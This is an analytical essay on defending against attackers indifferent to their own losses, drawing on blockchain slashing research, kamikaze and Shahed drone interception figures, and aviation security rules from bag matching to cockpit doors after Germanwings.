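Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries*, described an attacker who wants to destroy a currency to gain something outside it. They named this attacker after Goldfinger, the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more. The attacker might be a government trying to stop illegal trade, a protest movement or a speculator who has bet that the price will fall.

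Nakamoto argued that a greedy attacker would hold back because cheating would undermine his own wealth. That argument does not apply to a Goldfinger attacker, who wants the currency to collapse. Budish and colleagues also find little evidence that double spending makes a currency's price crash, so the threat of collapse is a poor deterrent even for thieves. For the same reason, a Goldfinger attacker could create a contradiction in the ledger and still fail to destroy the currency.

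Kroll and colleagues modelled an attack on Bitcoin as a game between Auric, who wants to destroy the currency, and Bond, who represents its users. Bond decides how much to pay the miners, who supply the computing power, and Auric has to spend more than that to destroy the currency. If the currency is worth 10 to Bond and its destruction is worth 4 to Auric, Bond pays 4 and the currency survives. If its destruction is worth more than 10 to Auric, Bond would have to pay more than the currency is worth to save it, so Auric destroys it.

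Bond may also be unsure how much Auric wants the currency destroyed. If every value from 0 to 20 is equally likely, Bond does best to pay 5, and the currency survives a quarter of the time. Auric might start a collapse by bluffing if his threats persuade people that the currency is not worth defending.

Auric still considers his costs, so he is not completely indifferent to loss. If he did not care how much he spent, no payment to the miners would deter him, although he would still need the means to outspend them.

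A slashed deposit may not deter a Goldfinger attacker either. Suppose his deposit is worth 34 and he has placed a bet that will pay 40 if the currency loses 80 per cent of its value. If the attack succeeds and his deposit is slashed, he loses 34 but still comes out 6 ahead. Slashing causes only 6.8 of that loss, because the collapse alone would have wiped out the rest. In 2013 Kroll and colleagues doubted that anyone could place a large enough bet against Bitcoin, and thought governments were the most plausible attackers. A government could treat a lost deposit as a budgeted expense.

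An attacker who only wants to cause disruption can do so without creating a contradiction. If he holds more than a third of the stake, he can stop Ethereum from finalising new blocks (making them permanent) by refusing to vote. The results on expensive attacks do not cover this, partly because a deliberate absence is hard to tell from a network failure. Ethereum responds by gradually draining the deposits of validators that do not vote. According to *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the project's website, this continues until the absent validators hold less than a third of the stake and the network can finalise blocks again. The drain ends the stoppage even if the attacker doesn't care about losing the money.

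### Whether the attacker can do it again

Slashing takes away an attacker's votes as well as its money, so it can limit an attacker it failed to deter. In *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) calculated how many contradictions an attacker can cause if the network removes participants whose guilt it can prove.

Suppose the attacker has half the votes. His first contradiction exposes participants with at least a third of all the votes, and the network removes them. He then has at most a sixth of the original votes out of the two-thirds that remain, or a quarter, which is less than the third needed to cause another contradiction. An attacker who starts with 60 per cent has up to 40 per cent after the first removal and can cause a second contradiction, but after that he has at most a tenth.

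The table shows what these results guarantee when message delays around the attack have a known limit. The last column applies to the slashing network that Budish and colleagues designed.

| Attacker's share of the stake | Contradictions he can cause | Share of his deposit he can keep after the first |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | None | Not applicable |
| From 1/3 to just below 5/9 | At most one | Up to 2/5 |
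| From 5/9 to just below 2/3 | At most two | Up to 1/2 |
| 2/3 or more | No guaranteed limit | Possibly all |

The limits on the number of contradictions hold even if the attacker places no value on his deposit. The network could enforce them by expelling him, even if it returned his money. Ethereum's guide mentions expulsion without further penalty as the mildest response open to its users. The attacker could buy more stake and come back, but Ethereum admits new validators slowly. Adding enough to double the total stake takes about 200 days, according to the guide, so honest validators would have time to prepare.

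However, a single contradiction may be enough for a Goldfinger attacker. Recovery is also disruptive, because it cancels transactions made before the contradiction. The cancelled period can be twice the maximum message delay, so if honest participants need up to a week to reach one another, they may have to undo two weeks of payments. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that if message delays have no known limit, no network can guarantee that it will recover while cancelling only a limited period of transactions.

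A large enough coalition may also escape removal. Automatic slashing takes effect only when validators process it, and Chung and Liu-Zhang show that a coalition in control of the ledger can block its own punishment. Slashing may then fail to deter even validators who care a great deal about their deposits. Chung and Liu-Zhang's model is idealised, and blocking punishment takes more power than causing a contradiction. An authority outside the ledger, such as a court or the wider community of users, could still act against the coalition.

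### Limits on capability and limits on motive

The rule that a ledger is safe while an attacker has less than a third of the votes depends on a limit to his capability, whereas the claim that he will not attack because he would lose 33 billion dollars depends on his wanting the money more than he wants the attack to succeed. Designers sometimes combine the two approaches. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, whose work Chung and Liu-Zhang cite, showed that a network can tolerate more than a third of its participants being potentially faulty if some of them are rational and respond to incentives. The network loses this extra tolerance if those participants do not care about the incentives.

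A bound on capability can also depend indirectly on motive. In an open network, the price of stake may be the main thing keeping an attacker below a third of the total, and someone who badly wants to destroy the currency may be willing to pay it. A company that runs its own servers can decide who has access to them, so an outsider's willingness to pay does not by itself give him a vote.

The bound can fail even without an attacker. Ethereum's guide warns that a bug in software used by most validators could lead them to finalise an incorrect ledger. More than a third of the validators would then be faulty, so the Byzantine guarantee would no longer apply.

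## Kamikaze aircraft and one-way drones

A warship has no guarantee like the one-third rule, which protects a ledger whatever its attackers want. Its crew shoot at incoming attackers and stop some of them. The Pacific war allows an unusual comparison because, from October 1944 to April 1945, the same American ships fired at both pilots who meant to crash into them and pilots who hoped to fly home.

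### The same guns against two kinds of pilot

The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary*, a secret bulletin dated 31 August 1945, gives figures for the planes of each kind that came within range of the ships' guns.

| October 1944 to April 1945 | Suicide planes | Other planes |
|---|---|---|
| Came within gun range | 784 | 2,152 |
| Hits on ships | 216 (27%) | 58 (2.7%) |
| Brought down by the guns | 568 (72%) | 356 (16%) |
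| Planes lost for each hit | 3.6 | 6.1 |

The guns shot down a far larger share of suicide planes than of ordinary planes, yet a suicide plane was about ten times as likely to hit a ship. Losses to the guns therefore cannot be the main reason so few ordinary planes hit a ship. About 97 of every 100 ordinary planes failed to hit anything, but the guns shot down only 16 or 17 of them. At least 1,738 ordinary planes, four-fifths of the total, neither hit a ship nor were shot down. Their pilots turned back, kept their distance, attacked and missed, or never meant to attack. There was no such group among the suicide planes, because each one either hit a ship or was counted as a success for the gunners.

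If gunfire frightened off most of those 1,738 planes, it had protected the ships several times more by scaring pilots than by hitting planes.

The figures also show why Japanese commanders kept ordering suicide attacks. Every sortie now meant losing a plane and its pilot, but Japan lost fewer planes per hit than before. The difference was larger in the U.S. Navy's April bulletin, which included planes that American fighters shot down on the way. In its example, conventional attackers lost 220 planes to score 12 hits, while suicide attackers lost 60 to score the same number. The August bulletin estimated that if all 2,936 planes had made suicide attacks, they would have scored about 792 hits, compared with 79 if none had. That assumes the gunners would have been as effective against nearly four times as many suicide planes, which seems unlikely.

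### How much of the gap was fear

Some of the ordinary pilots were scouting or harassing the ships and did not intend to hit one, but the Navy did not say how many. If these pilots explained the whole gap in hit rates, only about 210 of the 2,152 planes could have been trying to hit a ship, because 210 planes hitting as often as the suicide planes did would have scored the 58 hits. It is hard to believe that the other nine in ten were not trying.

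A smaller proportion of scouts would still matter. The example in the April bulletin leaves them out and considers only bombing and torpedo attacks. Of 120 such planes that get past the fighters and attack ships, 12 score hits or damaging near misses, or 10 per cent. Of 24 suicide planes, 12 score hits. The gap is then fivefold. (The numbers are round ones, chosen to illustrate the Navy's experience up to then.)

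The division into two groups is also partly guesswork. When a gunner shot down a plane at long range, nobody learned what its pilot had intended. *Own and Enemy Successes*, the chapter of the April bulletin that explains the counting, counts 196 such planes for October to January. The analysts assigned 40 of them to the suicide group and 156 to the others, roughly in proportion to the planes whose pilots' intentions were clear. Those 156 were the only ordinary planes credited to the guns in that period, so the share of ordinary planes shot down depends heavily on this assumed split.

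The hit rates are less sensitive to misclassified planes. If all 356 of the planes counted as ordinary and shot down by April had really been suicide planes, the hit rate for suicide planes would fall to 19 per cent and the rate for the others would rise to 3.2 per cent, still a sixfold gap. If ordinary planes had instead been counted as suicide planes, the true gap would be wider.

The 72 per cent figure overstates the gunners' success, because the Navy credited them with every suicide plane that missed, including any whose pilot misjudged his dive. The gunners also had more time to fire at a pilot who kept coming than at one who turned away at a distance, so the ordinary pilots' caution may explain part of the difference between 72 and 16 per cent.

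The most serious difficulty for defenders is the attacker's accuracy, because a pilot who stays with his plane can correct his aim until impact. Nobody could steer an ordinary bomb after its release. *Defense Against Kamikaze Attacks in World War II* (Nicolai Timenes, Center for Naval Analyses, Operations Evaluation Group Study 741, 1970), written for the Navy, estimated that only one in 10 to 20 of the bombing sorties that released their bombs could have hit the target.

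The tenfold gap therefore divides roughly into two factors. A factor of about two to four comes from planes that never released a bomb, either because gunfire drove them off or because they were scouts. The remaining factor of about three to five comes from poorer aim. Fear may also have contributed to the poorer aim, since a frightened pilot may drop his bomb early and from too far away. This division is no more reliable than the estimate it uses, which Timenes derived from a broader finding that kamikazes were seven to ten times as effective per sortie as conventional attackers.

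The clearest sign that gunfire frightened pilots predates the suicide campaign. In 1943, according to the April bulletin, Japanese pilots flew fairly direct attacks, lost many planes and scored some hits. In the first half of 1944 they pressed their attacks more warily, so they lost fewer planes and hit few ships. That summer the ships fired a good deal at planes that stayed more than 9,000 yards away without seriously attempting an attack. These pilots belonged to the same air forces that sent out the kamikazes a few months later.

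Fear was thus a real and probably large part of the protection the guns had provided, but its share cannot be calculated from the records. *Own and Enemy Successes* gives a single total of 936 for the planes that attacked conventionally and those that "withdrew in the face of ships' gunfire", without counting the second group separately.

### Stopping pilots who would not turn back

The fleet could do little about the pilots' willingness to die, so it tried to stop more of their aircraft. Surprise had been its worst problem in the Philippines. Ships there opened fire at an average range of 4,400 yards, too late to make good use of their 5-inch guns, which could engage at 10,000 to 12,000 yards.

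For the invasion of Okinawa, which began on 1 April 1945, the US Navy stationed picket ships with radar 40 to 60 miles from the transports. The pickets gave early warning, directed fighters towards the raiders and fired at any that came near. Surprise attacks became much rarer, but the pickets suffered heavy losses. A single destroyer could use its guns effectively against only one raid at a time, and inexperienced pilots tended to attack the first ships they met. The Naval History and Heritage Command's modern account of the campaign, *The Most Difficult Antiaircraft Problem Yet Faced By the Fleet*, reports 11 destroyers sunk and 63 damaged.

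Early warning made fighters more useful because the distance at which they met a raid mattered more than their numbers. The first fighters to arrive usually shot down about 60 per cent of the raiders, even when heavily outnumbered. Sending more fighters added little, since the surviving raiders scattered at the first attack. If one fighter for every four raiders met them 10 miles from the carriers, half of the raiders still reached the ships. At 50 miles only 2 per cent did, mainly because the scattered pilots had trouble finding the fleet alone. These estimates apply only to raids that the fighters found. More than half of the raiders that reached the carriers came from groups that the fighters never sighted, often because of cloud.

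Fighters could also intercept an attacker while he still depended on others to bring him near his target. The Japanese Ohka was a piloted rocket bomb that a larger aircraft had to carry within range. On its reported first use, in March 1945, US Navy fighters shot down all 16 bombers carrying it before they could release it.

The ships' own gunnery also improved. Ships used more proximity-fused shells, which contained a tiny radar and burst near a plane, so the gunner did not need a direct hit. In the Philippines, the 5-inch guns had fired about 1,200 ordinary shells for each plane destroyed, but only about 420 proximity-fused ones. Timenes warns that such figures may contain considerable error, because a smaller gun might bring down a plane that a larger one had already crippled. Ships also opened fire earlier, and their crews practised recognising and tracking targets.

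Analysts found that battleships, cruisers and carriers did better if they turned sharply under attack, while smaller ships did worse if they turned sharply, apparently because the rolling spoiled their gunners' aim. In this sample, 29 per cent of attacks succeeded against ships that followed the recommended tactics and 47 per cent against ships that did not. The Navy described the conclusions as preliminary.

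The next table covers only planes that began a crash dive. Its hit rates are higher than the overall 27 per cent because it leaves out planes that the gunners shot down earlier.

| Period | Crash attempts | Hits | Damaging near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–January | 326 | 37% | 17% |
| February | 17 | 47% | 12% |
| March | 35 | 31% | 20% |
| April | 288 | 27% | 15% |
| May | 171 | 40% | 9% |

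The defence performed best in April, although more than twice as many planes attempted crashes as in any earlier month. The Japanese needed an average of 27 attempts to sink a ship from February to May, compared with 14 in the Philippines.

In May the hit rate rose again to 40 per cent, higher than in the Philippines. The Navy compiled its April and May figures from incomplete reports, but the difference between the two months is hard to attribute to chance. One likely reason for the rise is that the May attacks came almost entirely at dawn and dusk, when fighter cover was weakest. Improved defences had lowered the hit rate for a while, and the attackers then found the hours when those improvements helped least.

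Task Force 58, the fast carrier force, had the best record. From February to April, 86 per cent of the suicide planes that attacked it missed, up from 52 per cent in the Philippines. The rate for other forces was 68 per cent. The Navy credited earlier and heavier fire, proximity fuses, better coordination between ships, more training and the use of whole groups of destroyers as pickets. It also listed the absence of large coordinated attacks on the task force, which was as much luck as good defence. The 86 per cent figure is based on only 64 planes, nine of which hit, and six more hits would have lowered it to about 77 per cent.

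The carriers' pickets also provide some evidence about deterrence. They worked in groups of at least a division of destroyers under a single commander. During the Okinawa campaign, they and the fighters they directed destroyed 113 aircraft, while only two of the destroyers were damaged and none sank. Later in the campaign, Japanese planes avoided these pickets if they could, and the Navy supposed that the enemy had realised attacking them was not worthwhile.

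If so, this was deterrence by denial, and it worked on a force that was sending its pilots to die. Attacks moved from daytime to twilight for the same reason, because air cover had made daytime losses too high. But in both cases the attacks continued, either somewhere else or at another hour. A force that avoided the carriers' pickets could attack the weaker ones around Okinawa.

### Multiplying the layers

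Timenes's study grew out of the US Navy's search for ways to stop anti-ship missiles after they sank an Israeli destroyer off the Egyptian coast in October 1967. Someone had suggested that an electronically guided missile built to crash into a ship might behave much like a plane whose pilot had the same purpose. The kamikaze campaign was the largest body of experience with such an attacker, so the Center for Naval Analyses used data from it.

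The study treats the defence as a series of layers, each of which stops some share of what the previous one let through.

| | Philippines | Okinawa |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide sorties | 650 | 1,900 |
| Returned to base | 65 | 190 |
| Stopped by fighters | 263 (45%) | 855 (50%) |
| Stopped by ships' guns | 148 (46%) | 576 (68%) |
| Hits and damaging near misses | 174 | 279 |

At Okinawa, half of the kamikaze planes that reached the fighters got past them, and 32 per cent of those got past the guns. Only 16 per cent therefore got past both layers, although neither layer stopped much more than two-thirds of the planes that reached it. A third layer that stopped half of the remainder would have cut that to 8 per cent. Multiplying the percentages is less reliable for predicting a new attack, because the same cloud or darkness can weaken several layers at once.

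Timenes extended the chain to estimate how often a kamikaze that had found a carrier would put it out of action for about a month. The kamikaze had to avoid turning back (0.90), get past the fighters (0.50), get past the guns and hit (0.32), and do enough damage (0.70). These probabilities multiply to about 0.10, or one sortie in ten. However, only about 3 per cent of the kamikazes at Okinawa chose a carrier.

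The estimates for the fighters are less reliable than they appear. Wartime analysts had put the fighters' success rate at about 60 per cent. Timenes lowered it to 45 per cent for the Philippines and 50 per cent for Okinawa, largely to fit the number of planes that the ships later saw. He also assumed that the guns had stopped nearly every plane that arrived but did no damage. The totals for planes sent and planes that did damage are therefore more reliable than the estimates of how many the fighters and the guns each stopped.

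The table also leaves out an outer layer of defence, the American attacks on airfields, which were a form of physical prevention. Timenes found that these attacks destroyed as many Japanese aircraft on the ground as the defenders destroyed in the air.

Despite these layers of defence, suicide planes accounted for 48.1 per cent of the American warships damaged in the whole war and 21.3 per cent of those sunk, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which Timenes quotes. The attacks spanned only 10 of the war's 44 months. They did not prevent the Americans from taking the Philippines or Okinawa.

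Missiles differ from kamikazes in ways that could not be settled from wartime records. Timenes thought the most reasonable estimate was that about a tenth of the suicide pilots returned to base, whether because of bad navigation, engine trouble or other reasons. Suicide pilots also seem to have avoided strong pickets. A missile or drone cannot be discouraged in flight, so a defence can discourage only the people who launch it.

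### Drones with nobody on board

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia now builds itself and launches against Ukraine in large numbers. Because the drone explodes when it reaches its target, its price is an attempt cost, which Russia pays whether or not the drone gets through. Shooting it down therefore deprives Russia only of the damage it would have done.

One-way drones are cheap, at $20,000 to $50,000 each according to *Drone Saturation*, a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Russia increased its launches from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, while often losing more than 75 per cent of them. By then, about 110 drones a week were hitting targets, nearly ten times the average of a year earlier. The report describes this as a strategy of attrition, in which the fate of any one drone hardly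 matters.

Ukraine has since become very good at stopping one-way drones. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine often intercepts more than 85 per cent of them. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation that helps publish a regular monitor of the air war, puts the rate at 89 per cent for April 2026.

These interception rates may be misleading, partly because much of the underlying data comes from the Ukrainian Air Force, which is a party to the war. Ukraine also relies heavily on jamming, which can throw a drone off course without destroying it, so a drone counted as stopped may still come down elsewhere. Many of the drones are decoys, so the rate for armed drones could be higher or lower than the overall rate. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones, according to *December 2025 Updated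 Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026).

Even with 89 per cent of drones stopped, 722 got through in April and 595 targets were hit, up from 515 in March. That is about 140 hits a week, more than CSIS reported in early 2025, although the two institutes may count differently. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* finds that reported damage from Russian missiles and drones rose sharply between 2023 and early 2026.

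About 15 per cent of the kamikaze sorties at Okinawa ended in a hit or a damaging near miss, whereas roughly 9 per cent of the drones Russia launched in April 2026 hit a target. But Japan flew 1,900 suicide sorties in the entire Okinawa campaign, while Russia launched 5,744 long-range drones in June 2026 alone, its lowest monthly total since February by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's count. Each Japanese attack required a pilot as well as a plane, but Russia's drones need no pilots, so the number it can launch is limited only by how fast its factories can build them.

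### The price of stopping them

For a time, Ukraine was paying far too much to stop each drone. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* puts the price of a Patriot missile, the American interceptor, at over $3 million. Using one against a $35,000 drone costs the defender about 85 times what the attacker spent. At that ratio, the defender runs out of resources first, even if every interception succeeds.

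Cheap interceptor drones now let Ukraine bring down a Shahed for less than the Shahed costs. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) gives their price as $3,000 to $5,000 and their average success rate as over 60 per cent. Allowing for misses, Ukraine spends about $5,000 to $8,000 for each drone it brings down, less than a quarter of the price of a $35,000 Shahed. Ukraine's commander-in-chief credited interceptor drones with more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February 2026. A defence ministry adviser quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026) put the interceptors' average price at no more than $3,000 and credited a single model with downing over 3,000 Shaheds that year.

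These claims come from Ukrainian officials, who hope to sell the interceptors abroad. The prices also leave out the radars, acoustic sensors and crews that find the targets. The cost ratio is less favourable to the defender when the target is a decoy, which presumably costs less than an armed drone. But the ratio has moved so far from 85 to 1 that accounting for these factors would probably not restore the attacker's old advantage.

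Supply matters as much as price. In March 2026 President Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian companies could produce 2,000 interceptors a day, a figure that the Konrad Adenauer Foundation repeats. Russia launched an average of about 190 drones a day in June. That capacity would supply about ten interceptors for every drone, but they still have to be in the right region with a trained crew when the drones arrive.

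Without a cheap interceptor for ballistic missiles, Ukraine stops few of them. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor reports that Ukraine stopped 17 per cent in April 2026, down from an average of 37 per cent in the first quarter. It suggests that heavy American use of interceptors in the conflict with Iran may have left fewer for Ukraine. CSIS gives a lower rate of 10.2 per cent for 2026. The two institutes evidently count differently, but both found that the rate had fallen.

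Interception can still influence the people who order the launches, because it raises the cost of each hit. If a drone costs $35,000 and every drone that gets through hits something, a hit costs Russia $140,000 when Ukraine stops 75 per cent of the drones and about $320,000 when it stops 89 per cent, and would cost $3.5 million if it stopped 99 per cent. CSIS estimates the cost at about $350,000 for each target struck, compared with around $1 million for the most cost-effective Russian missile. On these assumptions, Ukraine would have to stop about 96.5 per cent of the drones for a drone hit to cost as much as a missile hit. Russia might then switch to missiles, which Ukraine finds harder to stop.

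CSIS therefore also recommends attacking the factories, depots and launch sites, and restricting the supply of Chinese components that the drones need. Both measures directly reduce the number of attempts, as the American raids on Japanese airfields did.

Russian planners show some sign of responding to failure. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation found fewer nights with more than 400 drones in early 2026 than in the previous autumn, presumably because the largest waves had been no better at getting through. Otherwise the pattern had hardly changed since September 2025, and Russia was still sending more than 100 drones on about 20 nights a month.

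## Aviation security rules that assumed the attacker wanted to live

Some of the rules that protected airliners before 2001 worked only because attackers wanted to get off the aircraft alive. They did nothing against an attacker who was ready to die on board, whereas a warship's guns could still shoot down a pilot who was not afraid of them.

### Matching passengers to their bags

Under positive passenger-bag matching, an airline checks before departure that everyone who handed in a bag has boarded, and unloads the bags of anyone who has not. This does not require searching the bags. The US National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) explains that the procedure relies on passengers being unwilling to fly knowingly on an aircraft that a bomb will destroy. It adds that the procedure will not work against a suicide bomber, or against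 a passenger who does not know that his bag contains a bomb.

Bag matching assumes that the passenger travelling with a bag wants to survive and knows what is in it. The second assumption fails if somebody else hid a bomb in the bag, and the unwitting passenger may want to live as much as anyone. In that case, the person who dies did not decide on the attack, as with the Japanese pilots whose commanders volunteered them.

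Bag matching was attractive because it avoided a nearly impossible search. In the late 1990s American airlines carried more than 600 million passengers and roughly a billion bags a year. The Council's panel supposed that a bomb would destroy one American airliner every ten years, so inspectors would have to search about ten billion bags to find that one bomb. The panel judged that the airlines could neither open every bag nor put every checked bag through an explosives detector. Bag matching relies instead on the bomber being unwilling to board a flight that carries his own bomb.

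Airlines already matched bags to passengers within Western Europe and on all international flights. The familiar example of the threat was Pan Am Flight 103, which blew up over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, apparently because of a bomb in a suitcase that travelled without its owner. But on American domestic flights, airlines matched bags for only a small share of passengers, mostly chosen by a computer profile. The Council's panel thought matching every domestic bag would be impractical because it would slow down the large hub airports and raise costs.

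In *Safe At Home?*, Barnett, Shumsky and colleagues (2001) reported a live test that cast doubt on this. For two weeks in May 1997, 11 airlines matched bags to passengers on about 8,000 domestic flights carrying nearly 750,000 people. The researchers estimated that matching every domestic bag would delay about one in seven departures by an average of seven minutes, or about one minute per flight overall. They also estimated that it would cost airlines roughly 40 cents per passenger and require almost no cut in the number of flights. They acknowledged the difficulty of extrapolating from a short trial on 4 per cent of domestic flights to a permanent national system.

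Matching only the 5 per cent of passengers picked out by the profile already cost about 20 cents per passenger and added about 15 seconds per flight. Extending it to everyone would cost about 20 cents more per passenger and add about 45 seconds more per flight. For 600 million passengers a year, that is about $120 million and 7.5 million hours of their time.

The test measured how much bag matching costs and how much it disrupts flights, but attacks on airliners were far too rare for a two-week trial to show whether matching prevented any. In *Little Disruption to US Aviation if International Anti-Terrorist Measure Is Adopted* (2001), a press release from the operations research society INFORMS, Barnett says that "no one knows" what security benefit the change would bring. He compares bag matching to the protective seals on groceries, which may or may not have prevented poisonings, and suggests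 that many passengers would accept such a cheap measure just for the chance of a benefit.

The cost of saving each aircraft depends partly on how many bombers are unwilling to die. The extra matching would cost the airlines about $1.2 billion over ten years. If it prevented the one bombing that the Council's panel expected in that time, the cost per aircraft saved would be $1.2 billion. If only half of all bombers wanted to live, it would be $2.4 billion.

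The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 boarded four aircraft intending to die. They did not use bombs in checked bags, so they did not defeat bag matching directly, but security officials could no longer treat a passenger's presence on board as evidence that his bag was safe. Within two months of the attacks, Congress required explosives screening for all checked bags by the end of 2002. In May 2001, Barnett had thought such screening was many years, perhaps decades, away.

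Explosives screening looks for the bomb, so it works the same way whether the passenger is a suicide bomber or an unwitting carrier. Its limits are those of the equipment and its operators. INFORMS's *Making Skies Safer* (2008) reports that the government spent several billion dollars on detectors before anyone had systematically analysed how well the screening system performed. The article cites a 2003 study by Virta and colleagues, which found that screening everyone's bags provided much less security per dollar than screening only those of passengers identified as higher-risk. A later study by Jacobson and colleagues included deterrence and found that the comparison depended on how much universal screening reduced the number of attempts, which nobody had measured.

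### Cooperating with hijackers

Before 2001, American airlines trained crews to cooperate with hijackers. Crews were supposed to avoid a fight, go along with demands where they could, land the aircraft and leave the rest to negotiators and police. This was sensible because earlier hijackers had usually wanted asylum, money or the release of prisoners, and passengers were useful to them only as living hostages. Both sides needed the aircraft to land safely, and longer talks improved the chance that everyone would survive.

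Few people outside the industry were worried about terrorism. A speaker at a hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004) recalled a late-1990s poll in which 78 per cent of respondents thought poor maintenance was a greater threat to airline safety than terrorism.

The hijackers of 11 September wanted to use the aircraft as weapons, so a crew that cooperated helped them carry out the attack. The doctrine of cooperation broke down that same morning. Passengers on the fourth aircraft, United Airlines Flight 93, learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back. The aircraft crashed in a field in Pennsylvania, short of its target, about an hour and a quarter after the first aircraft had struck the World Trade Center.

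A doctrine that works against most hijackers can be wrong even if very few of them intend to crash. Suppose there are 100 people on board. If the hijacker wants to live, cooperating leads to 2 deaths on average and resisting leads to 10. If he intends to crash, cooperating leads to all 100 deaths and resisting leads to 60. With these invented figures, resisting saves lives on average once more than one hijacker in six intends to crash. If the crash would also kill 500 people on the ground, and resistance would prevent that, the threshold falls to about one in seventy.

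A crew usually cannot tell which kind of hijacker it is facing, so the new approach was to resist and to keep hijackers away from the controls. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the French accident investigators' report on the Germanwings crash, describes how this led to the modern cockpit door. After the September 11 attacks, the American government brought together aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants, who agreed that airlines had to strengthen their cockpit doors at once. They considered whether a stronger door might itself be dangerous and judged that risk small compared with the risk of an intruder. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, agreed. In February 2002 a ministerial conference in Montreal endorsed the same remedy, and the international standard now requires large passenger aircraft to have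 a cockpit door that resists gunfire, shrapnel and forced entry.

The door is a form of physical prevention, so it can keep out even a hijacker who places no value on his life.

### The door from the inside

A reinforced cockpit door protects passengers only if the people inside the cockpit want to land safely. On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. When the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. He did not answer repeated calls from air traffic controllers, or the knocks and later violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the captain had left, killing all 150 people on board.

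The BEA classified the crash as deliberate and concluded that the door, built to resist forced entry, had made it impossible to get into the cockpit in time. The co-pilot was suffering from a psychiatric disorder, possibly a psychotic depressive episode, so he may not have carefully calculated everything he did. But the BEA found that he waited until he was alone, which suggests he expected the captain to stop him. He seems to have accepted his own death but still cared whether his plan succeeded, much like the suicide pilots who tried to avoid American fighters.

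About 16 months before the Germanwings crash, a Mozambican airliner crashed in Namibia in an apparently similar way, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal. Regulators therefore had some warning that a pilot alone behind a locked door could be the threat.

The BEA nevertheless did not recommend changing the door. It considered several alternatives, such as moving the door behind the forward toilet so that pilots would have less need to leave the secure area, but judged that each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," the BEA wrote, and it thought an attack from the cabin was the greater risk.

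This was a judgement about which attacker is more common or more dangerous, and the available record could not settle it. The statistics include the Germanwings crash but not any hijackings the doors may have deterred. The BEA also complained that information about similar earlier cases was limited and hard to obtain.

### A second person in the cockpit

Since changing the door could not solve the problem, European regulators turned to crew procedures. AIN's *EASA Changes Position on Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2015) reports that three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, at least one of them a qualified pilot. When a pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant would normally come into the cockpit but not take the controls.

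EASA then surveyed the industry. Its *Summary of survey results on “Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation”* (2016) reports 3,784 responses from 56 countries. Individual pilots sent 86 per cent of them, so the agency also analysed a more balanced set of 268 responses from airlines, national authorities, trade associations, and samples of pilots, cabin crew and others. In this set, 81 respondents thought the recommendation effective and appropriate, 165 did not and 22 had no opinion. Critics across the whole survey worried most often about harm to security, and also mentioned new safety risks, distraction and extra work and stress for cabin crew.

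The survey collected opinions from people who had chosen to reply, and EASA cautioned that they might not represent the industry. It could not show how many crashes the rule would prevent, just as Barnett's test could not show how many bombings matching would prevent. There was also little evidence for the fear that the extra person would be a danger. FlightGlobal reported that an EASA task force had found no sign of any incident caused by temporarily letting a cabin crew member into the cockpit.

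In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide, after assessing its own risks, whether to require a second person. An EASA spokesman, quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, summed up the assessment as "how well do you know your crew". That can be hard to judge. The Germanwings co-pilot's instructors had rated him above standard, and none of the pilots who flew with him in his last months had reported any concern.

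The relaxation lasted almost ten years. On 18 May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommended having two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight. The agency said that experience with the policy had revealed no new risks that outweighed the danger of a pilot being locked out. That experience came from places where the policy is compulsory, including the United States, China and Japan, and from European airlines that had adopted it voluntarily. The recommendation is still not binding, and national authorities may accept another arrangement if an airline shows it is equally safe.

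EASA's main reason this time was that a pilot may fall ill while alone in the cockpit. A rule designed for a pilot who has collapsed cannot depend on what that pilot wants. The second person is there to open the door for the returning pilot and raise the alarm, and those tasks matter whether the pilot at the controls is unconscious or intends harm.

The rule's effect on a pilot determined to crash is less certain. It may discourage him, since the Germanwings co-pilot waited until he was alone. But neither EASA's survey nor its later review includes a figure for attacks that a second person has stopped or deterred. EASA stresses that illness and deliberate acts of this kind are very rare, so such a figure may never exist.

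### Finding the danger before the flight

The BEA focused mainly on why the co-pilot was still flying. He had suffered a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate had since stated that a relapse would make it invalid. His symptoms returned in December 2014. He saw several doctors, and two weeks before the crash one diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither he nor the doctors told the aviation authorities, and he did not give his employer all of his sick notes.

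European rules required him to report his own illness to an aviation doctor. The BEA thought he was probably afraid of losing the right to fly. He had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training. If he had become permanently unfit to fly, the company's insurance would have made him a single payment of €58,799, enough to clear the loan but little more. He had no other insurance against losing his income, and he had written in an email that the condition on his certificate was making it hard to get any.

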